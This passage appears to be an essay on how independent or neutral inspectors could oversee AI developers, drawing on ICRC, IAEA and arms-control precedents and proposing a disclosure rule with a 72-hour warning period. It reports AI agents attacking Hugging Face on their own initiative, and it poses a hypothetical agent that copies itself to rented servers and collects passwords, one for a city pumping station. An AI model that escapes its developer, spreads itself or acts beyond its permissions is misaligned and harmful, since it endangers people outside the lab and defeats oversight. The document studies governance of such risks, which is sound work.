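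OpenAI may withhold data from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but it has agreed not to hide data merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls it essential that Apollo have the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. The ICRC does something roughly equivalent when it says that a government has refused it access. Apollo can go further and list the questions it could not answer.

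OpenAI could redact any information in METR and Redwood's report that was not already public. The evaluators had included more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning in their private report. OpenAI let them publish 30 word for word, and they paraphrased others. According to a statement at the top of the published report, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. The statement is useful because readers learn something about what is missing without seeing it.

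The evaluators, Wijk and colleagues, also admit to a concern that the ICRC would recognise. They write that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their decisions while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their conclusions. Their candour makes the report more believable, but it also shows that a body that publishes its findings can still hold back to protect its future access.

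### Whom a rival government could regard as neutral

An evaluator can be independent of a company without being neutral between governments. Even if METR were completely honest about Anthropic, Chinese officials would still see an American organisation with American staff, working under American law. Redwood Research, Transluce, Goodfire and SecureBio are American too. The UK AI Security Institute answers to the British government, a close ally of the United States. Beijing would probably see the White House accord as the least neutral arrangement of all, because its auditors owe their role to an agreement between the American president and American companies.

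GCSP describes how Shanghai AI Lab, working with an organisation called Concordia, requires tests for extreme risks before release. Washington would likewise hardly accept their word that a Chinese model was safe. All these bodies resemble National Societies in wartime, which can do good work at home but can't expect the enemy to trust them.

A rival might still believe some of their findings. An American evaluator's report of a serious failure at an American company is more credible than a favorable report, because it goes against the country's commercial interest. However, some damaging findings also help the American government. The finding that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face on their own initiative embarrassed OpenAI, but if the target had been Chinese, it would also have cleared the American government of ordering the attack. Chinese officials would then have had good reason to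 want a second opinion.

Two governments may not need a neutral inspector. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, examined 99 ways of checking compliance in 33 arms control treaties. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other in 95 per cent of cases. Under the 1987 missile treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched the lorries leaving it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Neither team had to be neutral, because each reported to its own government.

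Inspectors can monitor missiles by watching lorries, without learning much about how to build them. To judge whether an AI system is dangerous, inspectors would have to understand a good deal about how it works, and a rival government could use that knowledge when they returned home. Governments would therefore have more reason to prefer inspectors from neither country for AI than they did for missiles. A neutral inspectorate also suits agreements with many members. Among treaties with several members, 47.4 per cent used institutional inspectors, about ten times the rate for treaties between two countries. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that such bodies solve the problem of organising hundreds of mutual inspections and produce findings that are harder to dismiss as political.

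One possible compromise would leave the close inspection to evaluators from the developer's own country. A neutral office would send an observer with each team, ask the same questions in both countries and give each country the other's answers. The observer would see how the evaluators reached their answers but would not take away any records. This would be less thorough than an inspection by a neutral team with full access, but each government would have to reveal much less to foreigners.

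The office would need people who understand the technology, and there are few of them outside the countries it would inspect. International arms inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Switzerland has some expertise, because two of its universities built Apertus, a language model whose weights, data and training methods are all public. Apertus is far behind the most advanced models, but a small inspectorate could use it to train its staff.

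### What silence would cost

When the ICRC keeps quiet about a camp, the prisoners bear most of the risk, but they also benefit when delegates return. An AI inspector who kept quiet would protect future visits to a developer, while the danger might fall on hospital patients in a third country who had never heard of the inspector. The ICRC's leaders made a similar choice in 1942, when they protected their work for prisoners of war by saying nothing about the Jews.

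Outsiders could also do more with a warning about AI than with one about a prison camp. A family that learns of beatings in a camp can only ask its government to protest, but a hospital that learns a runaway AI agent is breaking into a certain type of server can immediately disconnect its own. Silence is therefore harder to justify when an AI system is outside its developer's control or could soon be.

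Confidentiality would still be useful for most of what an inspector sees. Developers test models for dangerous abilities so that they can address these before release, and they will run or share fewer tests if every alarming result is made public. Some results would also be dangerous to publish. For example, a full account of how a model helped design a pathogen would help anyone who wanted to do the same.

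The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, keeps a state's technical information secret. But if its inspectors find a breach, its statute requires the matter to go to its Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, which can refer it to the UN Security Council. The board referred Iran in February 2006. Iran responded by ending the wider inspections it had accepted voluntarily, but it kept admitting inspectors under its binding agreement with the agency. The ICRC doesn't report breaches to a board of governments and decides for itself whether to speak about them. An AI inspector could follow the IAEA in keeping technical secrets while reporting dangers, but its inspections today would be voluntary, like the ones Iran ended.

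### A draft rule for disclosure

A developer could accept the following rule in writing before the first visit.

1. The inspector tells the developer about every finding at once and otherwise keeps it confidential.
2. The inspector must warn outsiders if there is direct evidence that an AI system is likely to cause deaths, serious injuries or the loss of essential services outside the developer's premises, and the developer has not removed the danger within 72 hours.
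3. The warning goes to the developer's government and to the government of each country at risk. It contains what they need to protect people, and leaves out model weights, training methods and details of flaws that nobody has yet repaired.
4. If the danger continues 30 days after the warning, or if the developer shuts the inspector out, the inspector must say so publicly.

The 72-hour period comes from New York's law on advanced AI, which gives companies about that long to report a serious incident. The 30-day period is a guess.

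The main departure from the ICRC's policy is that the inspector "must" speak. The ICRC's discretion lets it consider each case, but also lets it find reasons to stay silent. A duty to speak would give the inspector less room for judgement and make it harder for a developer to bargain over each warning. It would also protect the inspector from the accusation that it timed a warning for political reasons.

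A duty to warn would also make the inspector's silence more informative. Outsiders learn almost nothing when the ICRC is silent about a country's prisons, but if an AI inspector with proper access and that duty is silent, other governments can infer that it knows of no immediate danger to them. They might rely on that inference too much, because the inspector could have missed something.

The fourth clause deals with refusals. The ICRC was slow to confirm publicly that Russia had stopped admitting its delegates. An AI inspector would have less reason to wait, because announcing that a developer has refused inspection reveals nothing about its technology.

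### A hypothetical case

In a hypothetical case, inspectors visiting a developer in country A find that one of its AI agents has copied itself to 14 rented servers, nine in country B and five in country C. The developer had not noticed. The agent has been collecting passwords, including one for the control system of a pumping station that supplies a city in country C. It hasn't used that password.

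The inspectors tell the developer immediately. By Tuesday evening the developer has persuaded the hosting companies to shut down 11 of the copies. The other three are hosted in country C by a company that doesn't answer its phone. The developer asks the inspectors to wait another week. It argues that a warning would reveal that its agent can copy itself, which its competitors don't know.

The rule doesn't allow an extension. On Thursday at nine the inspectors send the three governments the addresses of the remaining servers and tell country C which password to change. They don't explain how the agent copied itself, though country C's investigators may work it out once they seize the servers.

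The result is acceptable only because the agent did nothing for three days. The waiting period gave the developer a chance to solve the problem quietly, but the developer had never been able to stop the copies without other people's help, and by Tuesday evening it had run out of ways to reach the last three copies. The second clause should therefore apply the 72-hour wait only while the developer can stop the system by itself. Otherwise, the inspector should warn the countries at risk immediately. Country C would then have been warned on Monday and could have changed the password within hours.

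An immediate warning would often be incomplete. The evaluators who examined the attack on Hugging Face needed three visits, between 29 July and 16 August, to get nearly complete records. After the first visit, they told OpenAI that they couldn't draw confident conclusions. The first warning should cover only where a system is and what it has touched, because an inspector can usually establish those facts long before anyone can explain why the system acted as it did. Some warnings will be false alarms, and the inspector would have to correct them just as quickly.

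If the agent had shown the same skill in a sealed test and never left the laboratory, the rule would have required the inspectors to stay silent. Countries B and C would not have learned that such an agent existed, and they might reasonably object. But a developer that expected the inspectors to warn foreign governments after every worrying test would probably not let them watch.

### Objections and replies

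Critics could say that AI developers don't have to admit inspectors. The ICRC has a treaty right to visit prisoners of war, whereas METR and Redwood had only OpenAI's invitation. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena, said that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the incident. They want a federal body that can compel companies to hand over documents and testify. Evaluators also have no equivalent of the ICRC's privilege of non-disclosure. California is suing OpenAI over what the state's attorney general calls a loss of control in 80 incidents, and a court in such a case could order an evaluator to produce its notes. Developers know this, so they may show evaluators less.

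The ICRC visited camps long before any treaty gave it the right to do so, which suggests that a useful practice can begin before the law provides for it. Until there is a treaty on AI, contracts could cover access, publication and the duty to warn, though a company can cancel a contract more easily than a state can leave a treaty. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) proposes a treaty with a narrow binding core, covering only loss of control over advanced systems and their misuse for biological, cyber or military harm. The same rules would apply to any system above a certain level of computing power and ability, whoever built it, much as the ICRC applies one set of rules to both sides. This proposal is an attractive basis for an inspector's mandate, but no government has yet agreed to be bound by it.

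Secrecy is a harder problem. A visitor to a camp may happen to see something of military value, but an inspector at an AI company is there to examine the valuable technology itself. Anthropic does not share its model architecture with METR, even though it trusts METR's staff enough to give them offices. It would presumably show a foreign inspector less. Governments also have secrets to protect. Bucknall and colleagues note that testing whether a model can help with biological or nuclear weapons involves sensitive information that partners could leak.

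Inspectors could work in the developer's building, on its machines, and leave with only agreed answers to agreed questions. The United States and the Soviet Union did something comparable in 1988, when each let the other's scientists measure one of its nuclear explosions. Those scientists measured a single quantity, but an AI inspector has to judge whether a general ability is dangerous. The same computers can train a medical model or one that writes cyberweapons. The mandate would almost certainly have to exclude military systems, just as the ICRC has no treaty right to visit political prisoners in peacetime. Excluding military systems would make an agreement possible but leave some dangerous systems uninspected.

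The incentive to reciprocate also looks weaker than it is between armies that hold each other's soldiers, because neither Washington nor Beijing has captured citizens to protect by admitting inspectors. Each has an interest in preventing the other's accidents, since an AI agent that escapes in one country can do damage in the other. But if American companies admit evaluators and publish the results anyway, China benefits without opening its own laboratories, much as Russia benefits from the ICRC's visits to Russian prisoners in Ukraine.

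Governments could reduce this problem by agreeing to one visit in each country at a time and exchanging the results simultaneously. The American companies have also let evaluators in without Chinese companies doing the same, so they must have other motives, probably the accord, the threat of lawsuits and public alarm over the attack on Hugging Face. It's unclear whether anything similar would move a Chinese company whose government preferred to keep inspectors out.

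A neutral body also could not rely on governments to demand inspections of one another. Arms control treaties often let a member request a special inspection of another, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that states tend not to use this right when a great power backs the suspected violator. In AI, the suspects would include the great powers themselves. The researchers propose automatic triggers, such as an unexplained change in a data centre's use of computing power, so that no state has to make an accusation. Such triggers could also work for a neutral inspector of AI developers, though a developer could set off false alarms or learn to stay just below the limit.

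The last objection is that the companies pay their evaluators. Anthropic directly funds Accenture's evaluation of its models, and the two have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before choosing it as an assessor. Goodfire turned the offer down, but OpenAI's recent interest in buying it still makes it an odd choice.

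The ICRC also depends on governments it may have to criticise, but it has many donors. An evaluator with one client is in a weaker position. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods. These help with individuals' conflicts but don't change who pays or chooses the evaluator.

A shared fund would do more. Developers could pay a fixed annual sum that they could not withhold after a bad report, and the inspectorate, not the developer, would choose the inspectors. The cost would be modest. The chemical weapons inspectorate has about 100 inspectors. Employing the same number for AI at $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year in salaries, or a little over $8 million for each of the six companies that signed the accord. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion on AI safety over five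 years, an average of at least $200 million a year. Chinese developers would have to contribute on the same terms, because Beijing would have little reason to trust inspectors paid entirely by American companies.
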